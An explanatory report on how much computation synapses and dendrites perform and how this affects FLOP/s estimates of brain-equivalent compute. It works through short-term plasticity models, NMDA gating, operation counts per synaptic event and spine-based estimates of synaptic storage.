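# Computation in synapses and dendrites, and estimates of brain-equivalent compute

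## Synapses, dendrites and the counting of brain compute

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another by brief electrical pulses across junctions called synapses. Since the 1980s, writers on computing have tried to express the brain's work in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the unit engineers use to rate computers. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form akin to scientific notation. Brain-equivalent compute means a number of FLOP/s that is enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs, given the right software.

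AI forecasters have long wanted an estimate of how much computation the brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to judge when AI might match human abilities. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, needs a related conversion, from total AI chip capacity to the number of minds those chips could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures the computing power of civilisations against that of the brain, but warns that the amount of computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

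Most estimates of brain compute start by counting the signals that pass through synapses and assigning a few arithmetic operations to each. If single synapses, or the dendritic branches they sit on, do much processing of their own, that number of operations is too low.

### One signal, from spike to spike

Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which holds the inside at about −70 millivolts. If the voltage near the cell body rises to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the neuron fires a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse lasting around a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon, a long fibre whose branches end at synapses on other cells.

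When a spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the end of the axon. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a gap about 20 nanometres wide. Release often fails, and its probability at a single site ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Transmitter that crosses the gap binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and opens channels there. The resulting current raises the local voltage at an excitatory synapse, and lowers it or holds it down at an inhibitory one. The NMDA receptor, common at excitatory synapses, passes current only when transmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised, so its contribution depends on recent events at neighbouring synapses.

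Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body. Current leaks out through the membrane along the way, and an input from a distant branch reaches the cell body smaller and later than one from close by. Inputs also interact before they reach the cell body. Two excitatory inputs side by side on a thin branch can produce less than the sum of their separate effects, because the first reduces the voltage difference that drives current through the second. Excitatory inputs can also produce more than their sum when enough arrive at once, because NMDA receptors and voltage-sensitive channels then reinforce one another and set off a dendritic spike, a self-amplifying event confined to part of the dendrite. The voltages that reach the cell body add together, and the neuron fires if the total crosses the threshold.

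### Point neurons and branched neurons

Most models of neural networks leave the dendrite out. A point neuron with inputs x₁ … xₙ produces the output

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where f is an output rule, such as a threshold, and each w is a synaptic weight: the expected effect of one spike through that synapse on the receiving cell's voltage. The review *Cellular computation and cognition* follows this simplification back to the model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, and objects that standard models have ignored the shape of the cell ever since.

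To put the branches back, a modeller can divide the inputs into groups, one for each dendritic subunit, and apply a local rule g to every group before the cell body adds up the results:

y = f(g(sum of branch 1) + g(sum of branch 2) + …).

Dendritic spikes enlarge the set of functions that one cell can compute. Suppose inputs a and b arrive on one branch and c and d on another, and the cell should fire for a with b or for c with d, but not for a with c or for b with d. To fire in the first two cases, a point neuron with threshold θ needs wₐ + w_b ≥ θ and w_c + w_d ≥ θ, so the four weights must total at least 2θ. To stay silent in the other two, it needs wₐ + w_c < θ and w_b + w_d < θ, so the same weights must total less than 2θ. No set of weights meets both requirements. A cell can compute this function if each branch produces a dendritic spike only when both its inputs are active, and a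 spike on either branch makes the cell fire.

A function is linearly non-separable if it cannot be computed by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The best-known example is exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) listed the functions that a simplified neuron with on-or-off inputs can compute. They found that adding a single nonlinear subunit to the threshold at the cell body lets the neuron compute some linearly non-separable functions. The subunit does not need to spike. If a branch saturates, giving the same output for two inputs as for one, the cell can respond more strongly to inputs scattered over several branches than to inputs concentrated on one.

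A point neuron can also be an adequate model for part of a cell while the rest needs more detail. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* reports a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. In the simulation, most branches in the part of the main dendrite nearest the cell body add their inputs linearly, so one linear unit can represent all of them, but a handful of branches need their own local rules.

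Extra functions do not have to require much more arithmetic. Carlsmith gives a toy example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear rule. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOPs. Sorting the inputs into ten subunits of 100 raises the total to 1,120, about 11 per cent more. Because a dendrite is a tree, it cannot have more places where branches combine than it has inputs, so with these FLOP counts the total can increase at most roughly elevenfold. Most of the arithmetic is in the connections. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* applies the same accounting to artificial networks. A layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections, as does a layer of four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch.

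### Three grades of computation in a synapse

The claim that synapses "compute" covers processes of very different cost. Three grades are worth separating: weighting, conditional response and weight-setting.

**Weighting** is the application of a stored strength to an arriving spike. Every estimate of this kind already includes it, because one FLOP per signal covers adding the weight to a running total for the receiving cell. No multiplication is needed, since a spike is either present or absent. Units in artificial networks do multiply, because their inputs are graded numbers that resemble firing rates, so each connection takes two FLOPs. But a rate summarises several spikes, so the number of FLOPs per spike is below two. More precise weights require more bits per number, but not more operations. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough. Proof that synapses hold finely graded strengths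 would therefore not, by itself, justify raising the FLOP/s estimate.

In a **conditional response**, the effect of a spike depends on something besides the weight, either the synapse's own recent activity or the local voltage. Short-term plasticity, a change of strength that lasts from milliseconds to seconds, is the standard example of dependence on recent activity. In a common model by Tsodyks and Markram, each spike releases a fraction u of the transmitter available, and the store then refills. If x was the amount left after the last spike, the amount available after a time t is

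x′ = 1 − (1 − x)e^(−t/τ),

with τ the time constant of recovery. The new spike has an effect proportional to u·x′ and leaves x′(1 − u) behind. Counting an exponential as ten operations, that comes to just under twenty FLOPs where weighting needs one.

A computer can do all this when a spike arrives, using the time since the last one. Dependence on voltage is harder to handle this way, because the voltage in a branch keeps changing between one synapse's spikes as other inputs arrive. A simulation may have to track it continuously.

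**Weight-setting** covers the internal processes that determine whether, when and how far the stored strength changes. Many molecules take part, and the outcome may not show in the synapse's signals until much later. The compute needed to model these processes depends on how often they need updating. If a synapse requires a 1,000-FLOP calculation once every 1,000 seconds, the average is one FLOP per second, no more than weighting requires at one spike per second. Complicated chemistry can therefore take little compute to model if it acts rarely. Carlsmith cautions, though, that even when the strength rarely changes, the variables that lead up to a change may need tracking all the time.

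The same grades apply to a stretch of dendrite. If a branch only shrinks its inputs by a fixed proportion, a modeller can include that loss in the weights, and the branch adds nothing to the compute estimate. Dendritic spikes count as conditional responses, and local voltage or calcium signals that guide lasting changes count as weight-setting.

### The baseline formula

The simplest estimate has three factors:

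FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each × FLOPs per synaptic event.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the synapse releases any transmitter. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. At one FLOP per event, the estimate ranges from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Direct counts of synapses support the lower part of their range. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 1.64 × 10¹⁴ in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, based on the brains of five young men. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, lists about 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, which gives a similar total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Figures for the whole brain are less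 certain. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, the research group AI Impacts settles on about 10¹⁴ and doubts a widely repeated figure of 7 × 10¹⁴, which comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000. The doubt is reasonable because 7,000 is an average for the neocortex, which holds only about a quarter of the brain's neurons. The upper figure of 10¹⁵ comes from a similar multiplication of round numbers, which gives every neuron a textbook maximum of 10,000 synapses.

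Firing rates are also uncertain, because they vary widely and the usual recording methods tend to pick out active cells. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second. The baseline range of 0.1 to 1 relies on calculations of how much spiking the brain's energy supply can support, one of which gives 0.16 for the cortex. At 0.16 spikes per second, and using the direct count of synapses, the neocortex alone would need about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. An average of 10 spikes per second across the brain would raise the top of the baseline to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

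The formula also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps per second, the same 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, at least a thousand times more than if they were updated only when spikes arrived. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also find that this spike-triggered approach, called event-driven simulation, lowers the requirement by orders of magnitude, though they note that it is difficult to use with neuron models whose voltages change continuously.

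Clock time matters even more for dendrites. Besides the charge for synaptic events, a full estimate needs a second term for the processing that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes:

number of neurons × time-steps per second × FLOPs per neuron per step.

For 10¹¹ point neurons, 1,000 steps per second and a 10-FLOP output rule, this term is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, equal to the top of the baseline. If each neuron has 100 subunits that take 11 FLOPs each and are recomputed at every step, the term rises to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In the toy case, subunits added only 11 per cent because every input was counted at every step, so connections made up most of the compute. When connections are counted only for the spikes they carry, subunits make up most of it. The size of the correction for dendrites depends heavily on whether subunits can be computed less often, such as only when their inputs change.

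Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms:

| Evidence | Term it could change | How |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical recordings from single synapses | FLOPs per event | Reveal responses that depend on history or voltage |
| Anatomy and measurements of storage | Number of synapses; memory | Correct the counts; show how many bits a weight needs |
| Models of synaptic learning | FLOPs per event, or per time-step | Put a price on weight-setting |
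| Experiments on dendrites in tissue | FLOPs per neuron per step | Show which local operations a branch can perform |
| Recordings from living animals | Spikes per second; FLOPs per neuron per step | Measure firing rates; show whether those operations occur in normal use |
| Artificial networks that imitate simulated neurons | FLOPs per neuron per step | Give a price at which one can copy a cell's behaviour |
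| Artificial networks trained on tasks | FLOPs per event and per neuron | Test whether simple units are enough |
| Energy use | Spikes per second; the total | Limit how much signalling and processing the brain can afford |

### Enough compute and the least compute

An estimator looks for the model of the brain's parts that needs the least compute to perform the brain's tasks, so none of these terms measures how complicated the tissue is. Carlsmith's test is whether a process inside a cell affects the signals that the cell sends to others. If a simpler description yields adequate signals, the model can omit the remaining biological detail. For example, in a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, the electrical dynamics of the dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. A program could replace those dynamics with a few lines of arithmetic.

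The difficulty of predicting a system is also a poor measure of what the system can do. Carlsmith observes that forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but this does not mean a hurricane could do a supercomputer's other work. Yet simple signals do not prove that the processing behind them is simple. The number RSA-240, a standard challenge in code-breaking, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons do not seem to be factorising numbers, but counting the bits that go in and out of them cannot show how complex their processing is.

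For most of the brain, nobody knows what task a given circuit performs, so nobody can check directly which details the task requires. Judgments about which details matter therefore depend heavily on where the burden of proof lies. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed start with simple models that have had some success and ask for reasons to add detail, while others start with the full biophysics and ask for reasons to leave any of it out. An inconclusive experiment may not change either group's view.

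Even a sound estimate of this kind gives an amount of compute that is sufficient, which may be well above the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only half as many. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), lists reasons to suspect that the brain likewise uses more compute than necessary. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Richer computation in dendrites would increase the compute needed to copy the brain's method, but some other method might still need less.

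### Memory and training

A FLOP/s figure does not measure storage. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts the weights of 10¹⁵ synapses at roughly one petabyte, or one byte each. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At the top of the baseline, that is over 1,700 FLOPs per synaptic event but just over five bytes per synapse. A model of short-term plasticity or learning that keeps several extra numbers at each synapse could run out of memory long before it reached the limits of the processors. Moving data between chips adds further delay. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. Carlsmith assumes that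 everything except FLOP/s is in adequate supply, so the estimates do not show which actual machines could do the job.

These estimates also describe the compute needed to run a system that already works. Engineers count training compute separately, as a total number of FLOPs rather than a rate. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs per image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training and running are usually separate phases in AI development, but not in the brain, because its synapses keep changing while it works and learning a new task is one of the things it can do. The compute needed to run a system that matches the brain at learning must therefore include the compute for adjusting its weights. A system that only had to tie shoes, and had already learned how, could do without most of that additional compute.

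## Electrical recordings from single synapses

Recordings show that the effect of a spike varies even at a single synapse, whereas counting one FLOP per synaptic event assumes that it is constant. In a paired recording, experimenters place electrodes on two connected neurons, make the first one fire and measure the response in the second. They often use an amplifier to hold the second cell's voltage constant, a method called voltage clamp. The current the amplifier supplies then matches the current through the synapse, and the second cell cannot fire and obscure it.

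Electrical recordings rarely isolate a single synaptic contact. Abbott and Regehr (2004), in *Synaptic computation*, show the responses of a Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum, to the same irregular train of stimuli given twice. The two traces nearly match because many tens of contacts contribute to each. If N release sites each release transmitter independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the total is √((1 − p)/(Np)) times its mean. For p = 0.5, that is 100 per cent with one site and 14 per cent with fifty. The traces therefore reveal little about how any single contact behaves, and Abbott and Regehr had to simulate the releases to illustrate it. Some pairs of neurons connect through a single release site, and recordings from these pairs can show individual successes and failures of release.

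### Depression and facilitation

A synapse that has just carried several spikes may respond more weakly to the next one (depression) or more strongly (facilitation). Depression lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and facilitation lasts up to hundreds of milliseconds. Most synapses seem to have both, and the initial probability of releasing transmitter largely determines which dominates. Synapses with a high probability tend to depress because they soon run short of transmitter, while those with a low probability tend to facilitate because their release has more room to increase.

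Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram (1998), in *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, describe depression with three equations:

dx/dt = z/τ_rec − U·x·δ(t − t_sp)

dy/dt = −y/τ_in + U·x·δ(t − t_sp)

dz/dt = y/τ_in − z/τ_rec

Here x, y and z are the fractions of the synapse's resources that are recovered, active and inactive, which add up to 1. A common reading of "resources" is transmitter ready for release. U is the fraction of the recovered resources that a spike activates, t is time, and t_sp is when the spike arrives. δ is an instantaneous pulse, so its term acts only at t_sp, on the value x had just before. Active resources become inactive with a time constant τ_in of a few milliseconds, and inactive resources recover with a time constant τ_rec of about a second. The current into the receiving cell is A·y, where A is the current that would flow if all the resources were active at once. Because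 the active state is brief, x rises back towards 1 almost exponentially between spikes, which gives the update rule in the previous section.

Tsodyks and colleagues give the example of a depressing synapse with U = 0.5 and τ_rec = 800 ms that receives 20 spikes per second. In the 50 ms between spikes, the missing resources shrink by a factor of e^(−50/800), or 0.939. At the first spike, x is 1, and the spike reduces it to 0.5. By the second spike, x has recovered to 1 − 0.5 × 0.939 = 0.53. That spike reduces it to 0.265, and it recovers to 0.31 by the third. The value of x before each spike settles near 0.11, where each interval restores what a spike uses up, so a late spike has about a ninth of the effect of the first.

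To see why this makes the synapse a filter, consider many such synapses receiving irregular spikes at an average rate r. The average of x settles at 1/(1 + U·r·τ_rec), and the resources activated per second come to

U·r/(1 + U·r·τ_rec).

At low rates this total rises in proportion to r, but at high rates it levels off at 1/τ_rec. The transition occurs near a rate of 1/(U·τ_rec), here 2.5 spikes per second. Doubling the rate from 20 to 40 therefore raises the steady total by only 6 per cent. Immediately after the rate doubles, however, x has not yet fallen, so the total also doubles, then decays to its new steady value with a time constant of about 50 ms. At high rates, the receiving cell therefore gets a much stronger signal about changes in the rate than about the rate itself.

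Facilitation needs one more variable. Tsodyks and colleagues replace the fixed fraction U with a running value u, which each spike raises and which then decays with a time constant τ_f. From one spike to the next, an interval Δt later, it changes by the rule

u_next = u(1 − U)e^(−Δt/τ_f) + U.

U is now both the starting value of u and the constant that sets how much u increases. For a synapse from a pyramidal cell to an inhibitory neuron, they use U = 0.03, τ_rec = 130 ms and τ_f = 530 ms. At 20 spikes per second, u rises from 0.03 to 0.26 while x falls only to 0.65, so a late spike activates about 5.5 times as much as the first. At 70 spikes per second, u reaches 0.54 but x falls to 0.18, so a late spike activates only about three times as much as the first. The synapse responds most strongly at around 22 spikes per second.

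Voltage-clamp recordings confirm that real synapses differ in this way. Abbott and Regehr compare three types under an irregular train averaging 20 stimuli per second. Climbing fibre synapses onto Purkinje cells depress, so they transmit best at low rates. Parallel fibre synapses onto the same cells facilitate and transmit best at high rates. Schaffer collateral synapses, which link two regions of the hippocampus, transmit best at intermediate rates. *The role of presynaptic dynamics in processing of natural spike trains* (Kandaswamy, Deng and colleagues, 2010) instead describes excitatory hippocampal synapses as high-pass filters, suited to the bursts that hippocampal cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. This classification may depend on the range of rates tested. It can also change in a single synapse, since chemicals that lower the release probability weaken depression and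 reveal facilitation.

Two connections of the same kind can also behave differently. Tsodyks and Markram (1997), in *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability*, found that the rate of depression varied widely across pairs of pyramidal cells. A single axon can form facilitating synapses on some types of target cell and depressing synapses on others.

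The equations summarize such recordings, and more than one set of parameters may fit the same traces. Costa, Sjöström and van Rossum (2013), in *Probabilistic inference of short-term synaptic plasticity in neocortical microcircuits*, showed that the usual least-squares fits can be unreliable for typical synapses, and proposed a Bayesian method. *The short-term plasticity of VIP interneurons in motor cortex* applies that method to recordings from one class of inhibitory cell, using versions of the model with two, three and four parameters. *Linear-nonlinear cascades capture synaptic dynamics* proposes a different model altogether. It is well established that a synapse's response depends on its history, but less certain how many variables are needed to describe that dependence well.

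Low firing rates also limit how much depression and facilitation matter. Energy calculations suggest an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex. If spikes were evenly spaced at that rate, the depressing synapse in the example would be more than 99.9 per cent recovered before each one, and a fixed weight would describe it just as well. Depression and facilitation affect the signal when a neuron's few spikes come in clusters.

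### Proposed uses for the filters

A synapse may filter its input without the brain relying on that filtering. Abbott and Regehr collect several proposed functions for it, and the strength of the evidence varies widely.

| Proposed function | Mechanism | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring repeated stimuli | Depression shrinks the response to each repetition | Recordings in living rats |
| Locating sounds at any loudness (birds) | Louder sounds raise firing rates, and depression offsets the rise | Proposed explanation |
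| Responding to proportional changes | The steady response levels off, so a doubling has the same effect from any high rate | Follows mathematically from depression |
| Removing redundancy from spike trains | Depression spaces transmissions more evenly | Simulation |
| Detecting bursts | Facilitation favours spikes that come in clusters | Simulation |

In the rat experiment, researchers moved a whisker four times a second while recording from a cell in the cortex. The cell fired only during the first second. Its voltage responses to later movements shrank until they no longer set off a spike. In further tests, the researchers traced this to depression at the synapses that bring whisker signals into the cortex, showing that the filter changes the receiving cell's firing.

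The simulations compared a depressing synapse with a facilitating one. Both transmitted about a quarter of the spikes when spikes arrived at 35 per second, but the intervals between transmissions varied by 0.7 times their mean at the depressing synapse and by 1.5 times at the facilitating one. The same spike train can therefore produce different patterns of transmission at different targets, though no one has yet shown that circuits use this difference.

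Pfister, Dayan and Lengyel, in *Know Thy Neighbour*, offer a single purpose for depression in place of this list. Their starting point is that a neuron's voltage varies continuously, while the cells it contacts receive only spikes. A synapse could help by reconstructing the sender's voltage. They assume that this voltage wanders randomly around a resting value v₀ and that the chance of a spike grows exponentially with it. The best running estimate, μ, then follows

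dμ/dt = −θ(μ − v₀) + βσ²(S − γ).

S is the incoming spike train, γ the spiking rate that the current estimate predicts, θ the speed at which the voltage returns to rest, β how steeply the spiking rate rises with voltage, and σ² the uncertainty of the estimate. Each spike raises the estimate by βσ². Frequent spikes reduce the uncertainty, so the next spike should raise the estimate less. The uncertainty grows again when there are no spikes. The recovered resources x in a depressing synapse rise and fall in nearly the same way.

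In simulations, a depressing synapse with five parameters tuned for the task came close to the best possible estimate over a wide range of conditions, and did better than a fixed synapse with three tuned parameters. *Synapses with short-term plasticity are optimal estimators of presynaptic membrane potentials* (2010), by the same three researchers, develops the argument further. This work is all theoretical, but it predicts that the depression at a cell's synapses should match the size and speed of that cell's voltage fluctuations, which experimenters could check by measuring both in one cell type. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that differences between one cell's synapses are a difficulty for the theory, and suggest that each synapse might estimate a different aspect of the voltage.

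The theory predicts depression that broadly resembles the recordings, but this is weak support because rival theories predict it too. *Sensory Adaptation and Short Term Plasticity as Bayesian Correction* treats depression as compensation for fluctuations in the sending cell's excitability over timescales from 50 milliseconds to five minutes. This compensation also requires synapses to weaken quickly during activity and recover slowly during silence.

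If Pfister and colleagues are right, synaptic depression repairs the loss that occurs when a graded voltage becomes a train of spikes. An artificial network passes graded numbers between its units, so it has no such loss to repair and could leave depression out. Estimates of brain-equivalent compute might then not need to count depression, although the term "synaptic computation" suggests that they should.

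Facilitation may contribute to working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, proposed that the brain can hold an item in memory by temporarily strengthening the synapses among the cells that represent it. Calcium left over from earlier spikes keeps the release probability raised, so the cells need to fire only now and then to refresh the memory. An input to the whole network can then reactivate those cells, because their mutual connections are the strongest. Although facilitation itself is well measured, its role as a memory store was a result from a model.

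Later work gives the idea some indirect support. Manohar, Zokaei and colleagues (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory*, conclude that both sustained firing and synaptic changes contribute. *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses*, from Neuroscience News, describes how MIT researchers trained artificial networks on a memory task that an animal had also performed. Only the networks with short-term plasticity produced activity like that recorded from the animal's brain, but the networks without it could also hold the information. This second result matters more for estimating compute, because it suggests that the brain may use short-term plasticity for a task that simpler synapses can also perform.

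Short-term changes in synaptic strength may also help a neuron learn. *Interactions between long- and short-term synaptic plasticity transform temporal neural representations*, another modelling study, compares a synapse of fixed strength with an idealised one that could set the effect of every spike in a sequence independently. The difference in how much the neuron can store with each is the most that short-term plasticity could add. The study uses the Tsodyks–Markram model to test how much of that gain a simple synapse could achieve.

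### Is random release useful or only cheap?

*Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* infers from energy use that the average release probability is 0.45 in the visual cortex of adult rats and 0.31 in that of cats. At those probabilities, more than half of the spikes that reach a synapse there have no immediate effect on the receiving neuron.

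One view is that the randomness contributes to computation. Abbott and Regehr point out that a spike which reaches thousands of synapses causes release at a different subset each time, and that the subset carries information because recent activity has changed each synapse's release probability. Maass and Zador (1998) modeled a single random synapse on this principle. Its release probability depends on one variable for facilitation and another for depression, and the depression variable changes only when release occurs. The pattern of successes and failures therefore depends on the synapse's earlier successes and failures as well as on the spikes. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in computationally complex ways.

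The other view is that unreliable synapses save resources. Where failures would do harm, the brain has connections with many release sites, which shows that it can make transmission reliable when necessary. Carlsmith suspects that it often doesn't because reliability takes more resources. De Schutter notes that some researchers think unreliable synapses save energy, but that nobody has proved it. Most network models leave out the randomness of synaptic transmission.

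The evidence so far doesn't decisively favour either view, and the two are compatible, since a synapse that uses few resources may still be a useful source of noise. The dispute has little effect on the FLOP count unless the randomness is the complex sort De Schutter has in mind. In the simple case, a computer draws a random number and compares it with the release probability. If the result is no release, the computer can skip the addition to the receiving cell's voltage.

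### The time course of the current

When a spike reaches a synapse, the receptor channels open and close over a period that depends on their type. AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory current, usually act within milliseconds, and NMDA receptors are much slower. This timing affects whether two inputs overlap enough to make the cell fire. Counting each event as a single addition omits the timing because it treats the spike's effect as instantaneous.

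Carlsmith cites an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of 40 FLOPs for the 20-millisecond response to each spike. Two operations in each of twenty one-millisecond steps would give this figure, but Carlsmith was unsure how Sarpeshkar reached it. Two experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the response's time course easily or omit it. One of them, Adam Marblestone, still warned that ignoring the time course entirely gives the wrong output, because it matters which spikes coincide.

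When many synapses share a time constant and each spike opens a conductance that decays exponentially, the sum of the conductances decays by the same factor as each one. A program can then keep one running total for all the synapses on a stretch of membrane. Each arriving spike requires one addition, and the total requires one multiplication per time-step, however many synapses contribute. A response that rises and then falls requires two totals and two additions per spike. Forty FLOPs per event is far more than this behaviour requires, unless every synapse has its own time course.

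### The voltage gate of the NMDA receptor

The NMDA receptor depends on voltage because, at rest, a magnesium ion blocks its channel even when transmitter has bound. Raising the voltage drives the ion out. At typical magnesium levels, modellers commonly take the unblocked fraction to be

1/(1 + 0.28e^(−0.062V)),

with V in millivolts. This gives 4 per cent at −70 mV and 23 per cent at −40 mV. The force driving current through the channel falls over the same range, but the current still roughly triples. Borghi, Nieus and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?*, liken the response to that of a transistor.

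The receptor thus detects coincident activity in the two cells. Bound transmitter is a sign that the sending cell has fired, and a raised voltage means that the receiving cell is already active, because of neighbouring inputs or its own spike. Transmitter stays bound for some time, so the two signals need not arrive together, but the voltage must rise while the receptor can still open. This gating also helps trigger lasting changes in synaptic strength and, when many inputs cluster on a branch, dendritic spikes.

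A weight fixed in advance cannot reproduce this behaviour, and the computation required grows with the length of time simulated. If an exponential counts as ten FLOPs, evaluating the gate and the current takes about 15 FLOPs per time-step. A program that did this separately for each synapse, at one-millisecond steps for 100 ms after every spike, would use 1,500 FLOPs per event. But synapses that share a local voltage can share the calculation, because the program can add their conductances before applying the gate. It then does the calculation once for each stretch of dendrite, which takes close to the 11 FLOPs per subunit assumed in the previous section. Sharing would fail if the spines, the tiny protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit, had voltages very different from that of the branch.

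### Counting the operations for one dynamic synapse

Depression and facilitation take less compute because a simulator doesn't have to calculate anything between spikes. Brian's *Short-term plasticity*, part of the manual for a program that simulates spiking neurons, describes the model as a few changes to the variables x and u at each spike, with simple decay in between. NESTML's *tsodyks_synapse*, from the documentation of a similar tool, solves the equations exactly, so skipping the time between spikes loses no accuracy.

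The count below assumes ten FLOPs for an exponential, one for every other arithmetic operation, and constants such as 1/τ_rec calculated in advance.

| Step when a spike arrives | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Subtract to find the time since the last spike | 1 |
| Calculate the decay factor for recovery | 11 |
| Update the recovered resources x | 3 |
| Calculate the decay factor for facilitation | 11 |
| Update the release fraction u | 3 |
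| Multiply u by x, and subtract the result from x | 2 |
| Multiply by the strength A and add to the cell's total | 2 |
| **Total** | **33** |

A synapse with depression alone takes 19 FLOPs per spike. The two exponentials make up most of the full total, which would be 15 if each took one FLOP and 53 if each took twenty. Updating x and u every millisecond would avoid the exponentials, since the decay factors would be constants, but it would take about 2,000 FLOPs per second. Updating them only when a spike arrives takes 3 to 33 FLOPs per second at rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

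Much of even this computation may be avoidable. Depression and facilitation depend on the sending cell's spikes, so all of its synapses with the same U and time constants go through the same changes. If a neuron's 7,000 output synapses fell into ten classes, a program could update ten pairs of variables per spike, using about 300 FLOPs in total. That is about 0.04 FLOPs per synapse, plus two for applying the strength and adding the result. The wide variation that Tsodyks and Markram found between pairs of cells limits how far synapses can share updates, unless the differences don't matter to the brain's tasks. Random release also prevents exact sharing, because each site's store depends on which spikes triggered release there.

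In the worst case, every synapse needs its own variables and random draw. With ten FLOPs for the draw and one for the comparison, an event takes 44 FLOPs. Adding all of Sarpeshkar's 40 for the time course brings the total to 84, which is within Carlsmith's high-end allowance of 100 for synaptic transmission.

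## Measurements of what a synapse stores and models of how it learns

Counting the FLOPs for a synaptic event takes the synapse's strength as given, but a synapse must also store that strength, which takes memory, and adjust it with experience, which takes more computation. Electron microscopy gives an idea of how precisely synapses store their strengths. Estimates of the compute needed to adjust them come mostly from models.

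### From spine size to bits

A spine with a larger head has more receptors, and the axon ending opposite it has more transmitter ready for release. Head size, which an electron microscope can measure, is therefore a good guide to the synapse's strength. The number of bits a synapse can store depends on how many different sizes it can set reliably.

Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the same cell, so any precise rule for setting strength should make them equally large. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus and added some from two other rats. In the 17 pairs they analysed, the two spine heads had nearly the same volume, with a median standard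 deviation of 8.3 per cent of the mean. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the figure was 39 per cent, and the sizes matched no better than those of random pairs.

The largest spine heads in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many bell curves with a relative width of 8.3 per cent would fit side by side in that range. They spaced the curves so that 69 per cent of the spines belonging to each would fall nearest to its centre, which makes each size about 1.17 times the one before. The number of sizes is then

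log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

The 69 per cent criterion is lenient. At 95 per cent, the same formula gives about 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits. If 31 per cent of spines are mistaken for a neighbouring size, measuring a spine gives only about 3.5 bits, even when all 26 sizes are equally common. But errors in tracing the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are, so the true precision could be higher. The estimate's main weakness is its small sample from one brain region.

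Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, equivalent to about 4 to 10 sizes. They used published measurements from many brain regions in several mammals, including humans. They calculated the Shannon entropy of the size distribution, which accounts for how common each size is, instead of counting the sizes that fit into a range. Most spines are small, so learning that a particular spine is small conveys little information.

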